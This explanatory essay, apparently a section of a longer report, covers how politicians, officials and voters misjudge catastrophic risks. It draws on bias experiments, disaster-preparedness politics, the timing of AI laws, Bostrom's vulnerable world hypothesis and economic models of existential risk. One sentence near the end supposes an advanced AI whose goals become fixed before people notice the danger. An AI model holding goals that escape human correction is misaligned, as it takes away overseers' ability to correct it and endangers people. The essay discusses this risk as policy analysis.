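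This doesn't refute Kahan, because values can influence which predictions a person finds convincing, and Koçak and colleagues studied only what people said, not why they believed it. Podcast guests are also a poor guide to the general public. But if the disagreement is really about predictions, diagnosing the other side's biases can't resolve it. Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger from AI is severe, likewise advises people on his own side to show that an opponent has the facts wrong before explaining the error psychologically, because anyone who knows enough biases can find one in any argument they dislike.

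## Do policymakers correct the public's errors?

Policymakers mostly don't correct the public's errors. In experiments that give both groups the same tasks, politicians make much the same errors as other people, although they do slightly better on some tasks and slightly worse on others. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on extinction risk. Even an official who judges a risk correctly may gain nothing by acting on it, because voters reward help after a disaster more reliably than work that prevents one. Governments often act late as a result, though several legislatures have passed AI laws before any AI catastrophe.

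### Politicians and citizens on the same tasks

The best-known evidence comes from *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017), a study that tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Two of the researchers describe the method in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018). The politicians answered questions on tablets and laptops during hour-long interviews, and several thousand citizens answered the same questions for comparison. The first task had 154 politicians, and each of the others had at least 300.

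The first task was a version of a classic problem about an outbreak that threatens 600 lives. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read this description, while others read the same outcomes described in terms of deaths.

In the second task, participants voted on whether to put another $100 million into a loan programme for small businesses that had failed to earn back its original $500 million. In the third, they chose between two economic plans, one of which was presented as current policy. One plan had 3 per cent growth and a 3 per cent deficit, and the other had 5 per cent of each. In the last, they chose between $10 million for a community centre within six months and a larger sum after two years.

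These results come from the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*:

| Task | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the risky programme when reading about lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the risky programme when reading about deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend the loan programme | 84% | 71% |
| Chose the plan presented as current policy | 67% | 64% |
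| Average sum that made waiting two years worthwhile | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

The wording of the outbreak task changed the politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and the citizens' by 35. With so few politicians, the four-point difference could easily be chance, but the result does show that holding office did not make people less susceptible to the wording.

The loan task produced the clearest gap. Sheffer and colleagues interpret it as the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue a project because of what they have already spent on it. But participants also read that the department expected to recover the extra $100 million in full, along with the $50 million or $200 million still missing from the original investment. Anyone who believed this forecast had a good reason to vote yes.

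Among politicians, support was 86 per cent when $50 million had been lost and 81 per cent when the loss was $200 million. If money already lost had driven the votes, support should have risen with the size of the loss. Politicians may instead have trusted the department's forecast more than citizens did. Given how forecasts tend to turn out, that could also be a mistake, but a different one from letting past losses drive the decision.

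Both politicians and citizens preferred current policy. Each plan was the current one for about half of the participants, so without a preference about 50 per cent would have chosen the current plan. The gap between politicians and citizens is much less certain, because it comes almost entirely from Canada, where 76 per cent of politicians and 60 per cent of citizens chose the current plan. Only 74 Canadian politicians did this task, and the left-wing New Democrats were heavily over-represented among them.

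Politicians were no more patient than citizens, but they were more consistent. About 30 per cent of them gave contradictory answers on the community centre, compared with half of the citizens. The interview setting may explain some of that difference, since people answering an online survey alone can click through it carelessly.

### Tasks on which politicians did better

Some results favour politicians more clearly. Vis and Stolwijk's *In ‘A League of Their Own?’* compared Dutch city councillors with university students. When participants chose between a certain amount and a gamble, the share who gambled was higher for losses than for gains, by 17 percentage points among councillors and 33 among students. Councillors were also slightly less likely to make the logical error of judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank employee than a bank employee.

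Vis and Stolwijk also describe an earlier experiment in which Dutch members of parliament were less likely than students to give too much weight to very small chances. Of these findings, this is perhaps the most relevant to rare disasters. But such experiments use known odds, and nobody knows the odds that a new technology will cause a catastrophe.

On other questions the council members did no better than students, and sometimes worse. Some read that 23 people were causing a nuisance in their town, and others read that 53 were. The two groups rated the problem as equally important and set aside about the same amount of money for it. Yet when Vis and Stolwijk asked directly, the council members agreed that the budget should depend on the number of people. They knew the right principle but didn't apply it when they saw only one of the numbers, as politicians usually do.

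Students did respond to the larger number, though they were thinking about a town most of them didn't live in. Both groups also thought an earthquake in Groningen was more likely than a natural disaster of any kind in the eastern half of the Netherlands, which includes the province of Groningen. Gas extraction has caused many small earthquakes there, so another is easy to imagine.

A broader review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer covered 162 comparisons between political elites and ordinary citizens. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, report that he found a statistically significant difference in only 19. Studies of politicians are usually small, so many of the other comparisons could have missed a modest difference. But if office or experience corrected these errors, more of the comparisons would probably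 have shown a difference.

### How officials read evidence

Ministers rely on civil servants to interpret research for them. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and of the British government's department for international development. They borrowed a puzzle from an experiment on the American public by Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which participants see the results of a trial of a skin cream:

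| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants see only the first two columns of numbers and have to decide whether the cream helped. The right answer is no, because people who didn't use the cream recovered more often. Answering yes is tempting because the largest number by far is the 223 people who used the cream and got better.

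The World Bank's *World Development Report 2015* published early results from a test of the Bank's own employees. Some staff saw a set of numbers presented as the results of a skin cream study, and others saw the same numbers presented as the results of a study of whether raising the minimum wage helped the poor. About 65 per cent answered correctly about the skin cream, but only 45 per cent did so about the minimum wage, which is worse than guessing at random. Banuri and colleagues found that errors tended to follow people's political views about inequality. Kahan found the same pattern among members of the public who were good with numbers.

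Discussion may help. When Banuri and colleagues let staff talk a problem over in a further experiment, some of the biases seemed to shrink. A real policy goes through many such discussions before a minister approves it, so experiments on individuals may overstate how biased the final decision is. Discussion is less likely to help if everyone involved shares the same politics.

Officials also pay too little attention to uncertainty. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to test how people change their minds after seeing study results. Policymakers began with higher expectations of development programmes than researchers and other practitioners did. They were also more certain, although they said they knew the programmes less well. Participants then changed their views more after good news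 than after bad, and they largely ignored how wide the uncertainty around a result was. Vivalt calls the second error "variance neglect" in a work of that title.

Neglecting the range is a serious mistake when losses are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example of an industry with ten accidents on record, the best estimate was one accident above $1 billion every 200 years. An official who noticed only that estimate might never ask what would happen if the true figure were one every 18 years.

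None of these experiments tested judgements about extinction, and it seems that *Representative Policy-Makers?* (Brunetti and Pourieux, 2025), a recent experiment with French politicians, didn't either. Estimating how ministers judge extinction risk therefore means extrapolating from decisions about small-business loans and nuisance budgets. This evidence gives no reason to expect their judgement to be better than the public's, but it is too indirect to show how bad it is.

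### What voters reward

A politician who judges a risk accurately still has to win elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied how American voters respond to spending on disaster relief and preparedness. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage in all 3,141 US counties. Relief spending consisted mostly of direct payments after a disaster, for example to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness spending funded measures such as flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

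Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings between elections. This prevents a county that always votes Republican, or an unusually good year for one party, from distorting the result. They found that the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but that spending on preparedness had no effect on the party's vote, on average.

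Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. That figure could be too high because it comes from past spending rather than an experiment. If counties tend to get money for protection after an unusually bad year, damage would probably fall in the following years anyway. The National Institute of Building Sciences, an American non-profit, later estimated that federal grants to reduce disaster damage saved about $6 for every dollar, which would still make them a very good investment.

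Voters' impatience can be at most part of the explanation, because Healy and Malhotra estimate that more than $7 of the $15 arrives within a single election cycle, early enough for the politicians who spent the money to take credit. But the benefit is hard to notice, because nobody sees a flood that a levee prevented. A family that gets a cheque knows exactly what the government did for it, and television crews film rescues more often than drainage work.

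Voters who ignore preparedness may not be irrational. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that voters often can't tell whether a preventive project is necessary or just benefits the politician who proposed it. The need for spending is obvious after a disaster, but before one, voters who are suspicious of expensive projects against invisible dangers will sometimes be right.

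### Do voters care about preparedness after all?

Later surveys found that voters were more willing to pay for preparedness than Healy and Malhotra's results suggest (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021, *Ready When the Big One Comes?*; Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*).

These findings don't necessarily conflict. Survey respondents learn about a policy from the question, but voters have to notice it themselves and care about it enough for it to outweigh everything else that affects their vote. People may sincerely support preparedness without knowing whether their government has paid for any. If so, politicians could win votes by publicising preventive work, at least when the danger is familiar. Survey respondents also give up nothing by expressing support, so the election results are better evidence of what politicians can expect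 at present.

Politicians may fail to use this support because they don't know about it. *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* (Pereira 2021) found that Swedish members of parliament overestimated public support for policies they liked themselves and relied too much on the views of better-off voters. In Switzerland, Pereira asked 2,917 local officials to predict how their towns would vote in two referendums. Prompting them to think about the whole electorate made them 4 to 9 percentage points more likely to name the winning side. If a minister wrongly thinks that voters don't care about preparedness, that error of judgement works like a bad incentive, because the minister sees less electoral benefit in preparing.

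### The tragedy of the uncommons

Voters can at least learn from floods and hurricanes, which recur fairly often. The American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that the politics are worse for catastrophes that are extremely rare or have never happened. His title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, because each of them gains by taking a little more. A society can learn to manage a fishing ground as the catches shrink, but it has no later chance to learn from a catastrophe that destroys it.

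Wiener gave three reasons for the neglect. People have no memory of such an event, so it doesn't come to mind. They become numb when there are very many possible victims. And the law fails to deter those who create the risk. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to be careful, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and after the worst ones no courts would remain to make it pay.

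The last reason doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a risk that could do $1 trillion of damage. It can lose at most $10 billion, so even a rational owner would ignore 99 per cent of the possible harm. Heavy tails make this worse, because much of the expected loss comes from events too large for anyone to pay for.

Wiener also suggested that experts worry more than the public about these risks, the reverse of the usual pattern. Nuclear power doesn't quite fit, because the public feared it more than experts did even before any reactor accident had killed large numbers of people. The atomic bombs dropped on Japan had already given people a nuclear disaster to picture.

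Wiener argued for acting early against catastrophes because people cannot learn about them from experience. Uncertainty alone would not justify early action, since almost every policy is uncertain. But he did not recommend precaution regardless of its consequences, because a measure against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

### Who pays to protect everyone?

Governments would have a reason to do too little even if their voters understood the risk perfectly. *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a 2014 policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, pointed out that protection from a global catastrophe is a public good. Every country benefits whether or not it helps to pay, so each would prefer to let the others pay. Most of the people who would benefit haven't been born yet, so they can't vote or contribute.

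The hypothetical AI safety programme from earlier shows how much this matters. It costs $100 billion and cuts the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth. The table uses the median superforecaster's estimate of that chance, 0.38 per cent by 2100. The last row treats the risk as spread evenly over the years until then.

| Lives that the government counts | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | $33,000 |
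| Americans only | $770,000 |
| Citizens of a country of 10 million only | $26 million |
| Americans only, during one four-year presidential term | $14 million |

If a life is worth $6 million, as in the nuclear accident figures, the United States should pay for the whole programme even if it cares only about its own citizens. The programme would not be worth funding for the small country, or for an American president who considers only the period before the next election. So for the largest countries, short terms of office may be a bigger obstacle than the temptation to let others pay.

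The result depends on the size of the risk. With the median expert's estimate of 3 per cent, every figure in the table falls to about an eighth of its value, and the programme is worth its cost in all four rows. If the experts are right, a government would need very little concern for foreigners or future generations to justify the spending. It might still wait, hoping that another government would pay first.

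### Do governments act only after disasters?

Pandemic policy before COVID-19 mostly supports the claim that governments wait for a disaster before acting. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international panel set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, warned that a fast-spreading respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Few governments acted on the warning before the virus arrived a few months later. The United States had used about 85 million protective masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and had never replaced most of them.

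The one serious earlier attempt came in 2005, when President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion for pandemic influenza preparations. Congress approved most of it. Bush had read a history of the 1918 influenza pandemic that summer, and a strain of bird flu was killing people in Asia. A vivid description and a small outbreak were apparently enough to prompt him to act before a pandemic had begun. But interest faded over the following decade.

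Governments continued to neglect pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 struck. In 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on preparedness over the next decade, but Congress funded only a small part. Congress had by then approved about $4.6 trillion in COVID-19 relief, around 70 times the proposed amount. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of vaccine projects that used mRNA, the technology behind the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they postponed its most disputed part, which covers sharing samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them.

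So a disaster doesn't guarantee that a government will prepare for the next one, and some governments have prepared for disasters that have never happened. In 1998 NASA, with the backing of Congress, set out to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and it later succeeded. Scientists had not confirmed any deaths from an asteroid in recorded history, although astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994. The search was cheap, and no industry lost money because of it.

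### The timing of AI laws

AI policy is a mixed case. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT. California and New York also passed laws on the most advanced AI models before any AI catastrophe had occurred. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims.

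| Measure | Date agreed | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | partly in force, with duties for high-risk uses postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | in effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | voluntary |

The dates for the European and New York laws come from the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

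These laws show that governments sometimes act before a disaster, but they were fairly easy to pass. Companies bear most of the expense, so politicians didn't have to cut spending that voters would miss. The two American laws mainly require developers to disclose information, and California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems before they took effect, and rules may be easier to delay when no disaster has made them popular.

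The American federal government has acted on AI mainly after scares. Its order on early government access to new AI models followed a scare, and the White House accord came two months after the Hugging Face incident. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

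The timing doesn't prove that the scares caused either measure, but they probably played some part. Neither scare was a disaster, so governments may be able to learn from near misses. That is encouraging if nobody could learn from the worst outcomes afterwards. The response to the Hugging Face incident was voluntary, which is less encouraging.

### Do AI policymakers demand zero risk?

Opponents of AI regulation often make the opposite charge, that policymakers refuse to accept any risk and ignore what people lose when a useful technology arrives late. Lawmakers have sometimes done this. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, however small the dose or the danger to people. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the rule became harder to defend, and Congress dropped it for pesticide residues in 1996.

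The main AI laws don't require zero risk, though some campaigners come closer to demanding it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risk to an acceptable level, which implies that some will remain. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks but not to prove that there are none.

Incentives are also a problem. A regulator who approves a harmful drug can expect angry headlines naming the victims, but patients who die waiting for a good drug that was delayed are much harder to identify. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, in *The Biases of Policymakers*, found that officials were more averse to risk when making policy decisions, as one would expect if they feared blame.

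Fear of blame can make officials too cautious about familiar harms and not cautious enough about unprecedented ones. Familiar harms have victims who can complain, while an unprecedented harm may never happen during an official's career. European policy in 2026 showed a little of this pattern, as lawmakers moved faster on a harm that already had identifiable victims. The law that postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems also included a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. There are good reasons for the ban, and most of the postponed duties concern uses such as hiring and credit, not catastrophes.

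## Why can the same bias cost more as technology grows more powerful?

The same error of judgement can cause larger losses when technology is more powerful, because there is more to lose. Whether it does depends largely on the kind of error and on how much protection costs. A society that treats every risk as a tenth of its true size may lose no more from this error as the possible disaster gets larger, but one whose concern stops growing once a disaster reaches a certain size loses more and more. Powerful technology also brings larger benefits and better protection, so too much caution can lead to larger losses too.

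### The premises

Beckstead and Ord supply four of the five premises for the argument that biases become more harmful as technology grows more powerful. New technologies may do far more harm than old ones. They may be harder to control than nuclear weapons, which could let small states or even private groups cause a global disaster. They may develop too quickly for governments to prepare. And nobody can learn by trial and error how to prevent a disaster that ends humanity.

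Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), the first atomic bombs were a thousand times as destructive as earlier weapons, and hydrogen bombs were a thousand times as destructive as the first atomic bombs. The United States bombed Hiroshima only six years after Albert Einstein first warned President Roosevelt about such a weapon.

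The remaining premise is that people tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 officials misjudge a risk independently, some too high and some too low, the error in their average is typically about a tenth of one official's error. But if they all underrate the risk tenfold, their average is also ten times too low. The experiments on politicians and citizens suggest that many errors are shared in this way.

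The 2014 brief also estimates what is at stake. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, which makes next year's income worth about 3 per cent less than this year's, all future output was worth over $2,000 trillion, even without growth. The calculation assumes a 10 per cent chance of a global catastrophe over a century, or 0.1 per cent a year, and supposes that the catastrophe would destroy a tenth of that value:

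$2,000 trillion × 0.1 × 0.001 = $200 billion a year

The 10 per cent estimate comes from participants at a 2008 conference on global risks in Oxford, who were probably more worried than most people. With a 1 per cent chance, the answer would be $20 billion. The calculation also assumes that the risk is removed completely, which no programme could do. But it shows how the stakes grow with the economy. Mistaking a 10 per cent risk for a 1 per cent risk undervalues safety by $180 billion a year, and by $360 billion if world output doubles.

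### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known version of the argument. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

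Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Such an event would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

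He describes four ways in which this could happen:

| Source of danger | Bostrom's example | Why people would cause the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | a few people want to |
| Striking first becomes safe | nuclear submarines that an enemy can easily track | each side fears that the other will attack |
| Small harms add up | global warming several times stronger than the real kind | each person gains a little by contributing |
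| A technology has a hidden danger | a physics experiment that destroys the Earth | they think it is safe |

Only the hidden danger requires anyone to misjudge a risk. In the other cases, people could see the danger clearly and still cause the disaster because they want it or their incentives favour it. The urn is therefore a better argument that powerful technology is dangerous than that it makes biases more harmful. Biases still affect whether governments prepare in time.

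Mass destruction becomes more likely as more people gain access to a technology that can cause it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. If the figure is exactly one in a million, the chance that a typical group of 1,000 people includes at least one such person is 0.1 per cent. The chance is 63 per cent for a group of a million, and a group of ten million is almost certain to include one.

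Halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with some future weapon. Suppose the number is between one and a million, and is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold ranges (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on). Halving the number of willing attackers is a shift of less than a third of one range, so it lowers the chance of devastation by only about 5 percentage points.

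Independent mistakes also stop cancelling out when any one actor can cause a disaster, because the others' good judgement can't prevent it. If each of 100 laboratories has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment safe, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse.

### A model of bias and protection

A small model shows how the cost of an error changes as the possible loss grows. The numbers are made up. A disaster would cost L, and its chance is p if nobody does anything. Each billion dollars of protection cuts the remaining chance by 63 per cent, so spending x billion leaves a chance of p × e^(−x). Society wants the lowest total of expected loss and spending:

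total cost = p × L × e^(−x) + x

It should keep spending until the remaining expected loss is $1 billion, because after that another dollar of protection prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. If p is 10 per cent and L is $1 trillion, it should spend $4.6 billion, which brings the total cost, including the remaining expected loss, to $5.6 billion.

Now suppose society underrates the risk tenfold. It stops spending on protection when the expected loss seems to be $1 billion but is really $10 billion. This saves $2.3 billion on protection but adds $9 billion to expected losses, so the error costs $6.7 billion. If the possible loss is 100 times larger, the same error still costs $6.7 billion, because society spends $4.6 billion more on protection in response to the larger loss, even though it underrates the risk.

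Scope neglect has a different effect. Suppose people respond to any loss above $1 trillion as if it were $1 trillion. Spending then stays at $4.6 billion and the chance of disaster stops falling, however large the disaster becomes. If C is the largest loss that people respond to, the extra cost in billions is

L/C − 1 − ln(L/C)

Real scope neglect is less extreme. In the drinking-water survey described earlier, people's willingness to pay rose by about 65 per cent for each tenfold increase in risk. The table includes a society whose concern grows at that rate above $1 trillion. The last column uses the tenfold error again but assumes weaker protection, where spending x billion cuts the chance only to p/(1 + x). The first billion halves the chance, and each further halving costs twice as much as the last.

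| Possible loss | Tenfold error | Concern stops at $1 trillion | Concern grows 65% per tenfold loss | Tenfold error, weaker protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $6.7 billion | 0 | 0 | $15 billion |
| $10 trillion | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $47 billion |
| $100 trillion | $6.7 billion | $94 billion | $32 billion | $148 billion |

With weaker protection, even the tenfold error costs more as the possible loss grows. The extra cost rises with the square root of the possible loss, so a possible loss 100 times larger makes the extra cost ten times larger.

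The most expensive error is to ignore the risk altogether, as people may do when a disaster has never happened. When effective protection is available, a society loses $94 billion by spending nothing if the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and almost $10 trillion if it would cost $100 trillion.

So scope neglect and ignoring a risk completely both cost more as technology grows more powerful. A constant tenfold error costs more only if protection is weak or becomes more expensive. If the more powerful technology made each reduction in risk cost ten times as much, the tenfold error would cost $67 billion instead of $6.7 billion.

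The model leaves out learning. People who survive a disaster can see that they spent too little and correct the error, but they can't do so after ruin. The model therefore understates the harm from bias when the worst outcome is extinction.

### Does growth make people safer?

Technology and wealth also protect people. Beckstead and Ord note that British incomes rose more than sevenfold over 150 years while life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80. These gains are net of the harm from accidents and side effects.

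Many familiar hazards have become less deadly even as machines have become more powerful. Americans suffered about 24 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 1921 and fewer than 1.5 a century later. Natural disasters killed around half a million people a year in the 1920s and roughly a tenth as many in the 2010s, although the world's population had more than tripled. But car crashes and floods happen often enough for people to learn from them, so this record is weak evidence about disasters that have never happened.

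Economists have asked whether growth could also lower the risk of extinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", when technology is dangerous enough to destroy it but people are not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

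Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stopping growth is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. Growth can bring technical solutions sooner and make society willing to pay for safety sooner. The growth rate that minimises total risk is therefore typically above zero and may be high.

Suppose a dangerous stage of development carries a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction a year. The total risk is 18 per cent if the stage lasts 100 years, and 9.5 per cent if faster growth shortens it to 50. But if moving twice as fast also doubles the yearly risk, for instance because developers skip tests, the total is 18 per cent again. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) accept that acceleration can increase risk when it contributes to the danger directly or when policy fails badly enough.

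Critics doubt that the model describes the worst dangers. According to a summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the model in Aschenbrenner's original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, links risk to consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Spending more of the world's income on safety might then do little about them. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, one commenter pointed out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are.

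The benefits of growth also depend on people noticing the risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that if an advanced AI system's goals become fixed before people realise the danger, people may underestimate the risk and never take the necessary measures. A bias that merely delayed spending on safety would then do permanent harm. Aschenbrenner adds in his own paper that preventing an eventual catastrophe may be impossible if a larger economy increases risk strongly enough and research has rapidly diminishing returns. Errors would do more harm in that case, as they do under the weaker protection in the table.

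### How much protection is worth buying?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses nearly the same formula as the small model above, except that spending can remove only part of the risk. In his main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Valuing a life at $10 million, as American agencies do, Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year on protection. He also ran 10 million simulations with other plausible inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across the simulations and was zero in a third of them.

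The 15.8 per cent figure doesn't seem to follow from the inputs. Jones values the removable part of the risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of it, a benefit worth 0.3 of a year's GDP. Jones appears to value lives in years of income but count spending in ten-year blocks, which makes protection appear to cost a tenth of what it does. With matching units, the best amount to spend in his main case would be zero. It would become positive if the risk were above about 2.4 per cent, or if protection were about 2.4 times as effective.

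Jones's simpler point still holds. Even without counting future generations, if a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than average yearly income. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more on catastrophic risks than governments now do. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes, as in the earlier example of an AI safety programme.

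### The cost of too much caution

The small model seems to favour caution only with the stronger protection, where overrating a risk tenfold costs $1.4 billion and underrating it tenfold costs $6.7 billion. With the weaker protection, both errors cost exactly the same.

Caution can also mean giving up the technology instead of paying for safeguards. Suppose a technology would bring benefits of $100 billion a year and expected harm of $20 billion. A government that overestimates the harm tenfold, at $200 billion, bans it, and society loses a net $80 billion a year. If the technology were powerful enough to make both the benefits and the harm ten times as large, the same error would cost $800 billion a year.

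Jones examined a similar choice in a 2024 paper, asking what risk of extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth from AI. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* replies that the case is weaker if developers can pause to work on safety, or if the economy can keep growing without advanced AI. Extinction would permanently end the benefits that a pause only delays, although some people would die during the delay from diseases that AI might have cured.

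Nuclear power is the most disputed example of excessive caution. After the Fukushima disaster, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors, and coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures cost society 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly through deaths from the added air pollution.

The heavy tail of nuclear losses doesn't obviously justify that cost. If losses from a single accident are capped at 100 times the cost of Fukushima, the accident model described earlier implies an average loss of about $20 billion a year worldwide. Germany had 17 of the world's roughly 440 reactors in 2011. If their risk was typical, their share of that loss was about $800 million a year, well below even the lower estimate of what the closures cost.

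Opponents of nuclear power also cite waste, the spread of nuclear weapons and the chance that the accident model is wrong. They dispute how far fear has held the industry back, since new reactors are expensive and often late. Supporters reply that excessive safety rules caused some of the expense. The German closures are a clearer case of harmful caution because the reactors were already built, so construction costs were no longer a reason to close them.

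### Would surveillance protect people?

Bostrom considers a much more drastic precaution. Governments might need to watch everybody all the time to stop anyone from using a weapon of mass destruction that is easy to make. He imagines that everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which sends recordings to AI systems. When the AI detects suspicious activity, an officer reviews the recording and can send the police. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output. Some dangers would also require a global authority able to overrule states.

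He doesn't conclude that the world should build this. He warns that surveillance could help despots and that a harmful ideology could permanently capture a world government. He argues for considering it early because such a system would take years to build, but the warning before a disaster might be only days or hours. He also suggests more limited measures, such as checking the staff of some biology laboratories and allowing only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order. Developers could also delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them.

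Critics of Bostrom's urn model say it treats each invention as dangerous or safe by itself. A cheap vaccine can make an engineered virus much less dangerous, so later inventions can reduce the danger from earlier ones. Bostrom accepts that the order of inventions matters and that the basic model is too simple. It is hard to know in advance whether a protective invention will arrive in time.

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that civilisation could collapse without any "black ball" (a single technology that destroys it), because individually harmless inventions can together make it fragile. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, while a modern one may also need satellites, computer chips and remote servers. If a system needs 50 parts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 39 per cent. Surveillance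 of would-be attackers wouldn't reveal this danger. Manheim's conclusion assumes that people keep choosing efficiency over resilience, and he acknowledges that engineers have made computer networks resilient by design.

A government strong enough to prevent every attack could do enormous harm itself, and states have committed many of the worst mass killings in history. Such a government would also have to judge which inventions were dangerous. Today, if one country bans a useful technology or permits a harmful one, others can choose differently and everyone can compare the results. If a single global authority misjudged a technology, the mistake would apply everywhere, and no country's experience with a different policy could reveal it.

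## How can policy be made when neither forecasts nor intuition can be trusted?

Governments can make reasonable decisions about extreme risks without a reliable forecast, but no single method works for every risk. Cost-benefit analysis fails when the answer depends mainly on the assumed worst case. A ban on anything that could cause ruin is little help when doing nothing could also cause ruin. Preparing to limit damage is worthwhile under a wide range of estimates, but it helps least with disasters that nobody survives. Insurance and forecasting skill are also weakest for the most extreme events. Wider public participation is more useful for deciding what to protect than for estimating the danger.

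### The dismal theorem

In cost-benefit analysis, a government compares the cost of protection with the expected loss it would prevent. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argued that this comparison can break down when nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be.

The argument starts from the idea that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. Weitzman values an extra dollar at C^(−η), a standard formula in which C is consumption and η (eta) measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, a typical estimate, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable when consumption falls to a tenth of its present level.

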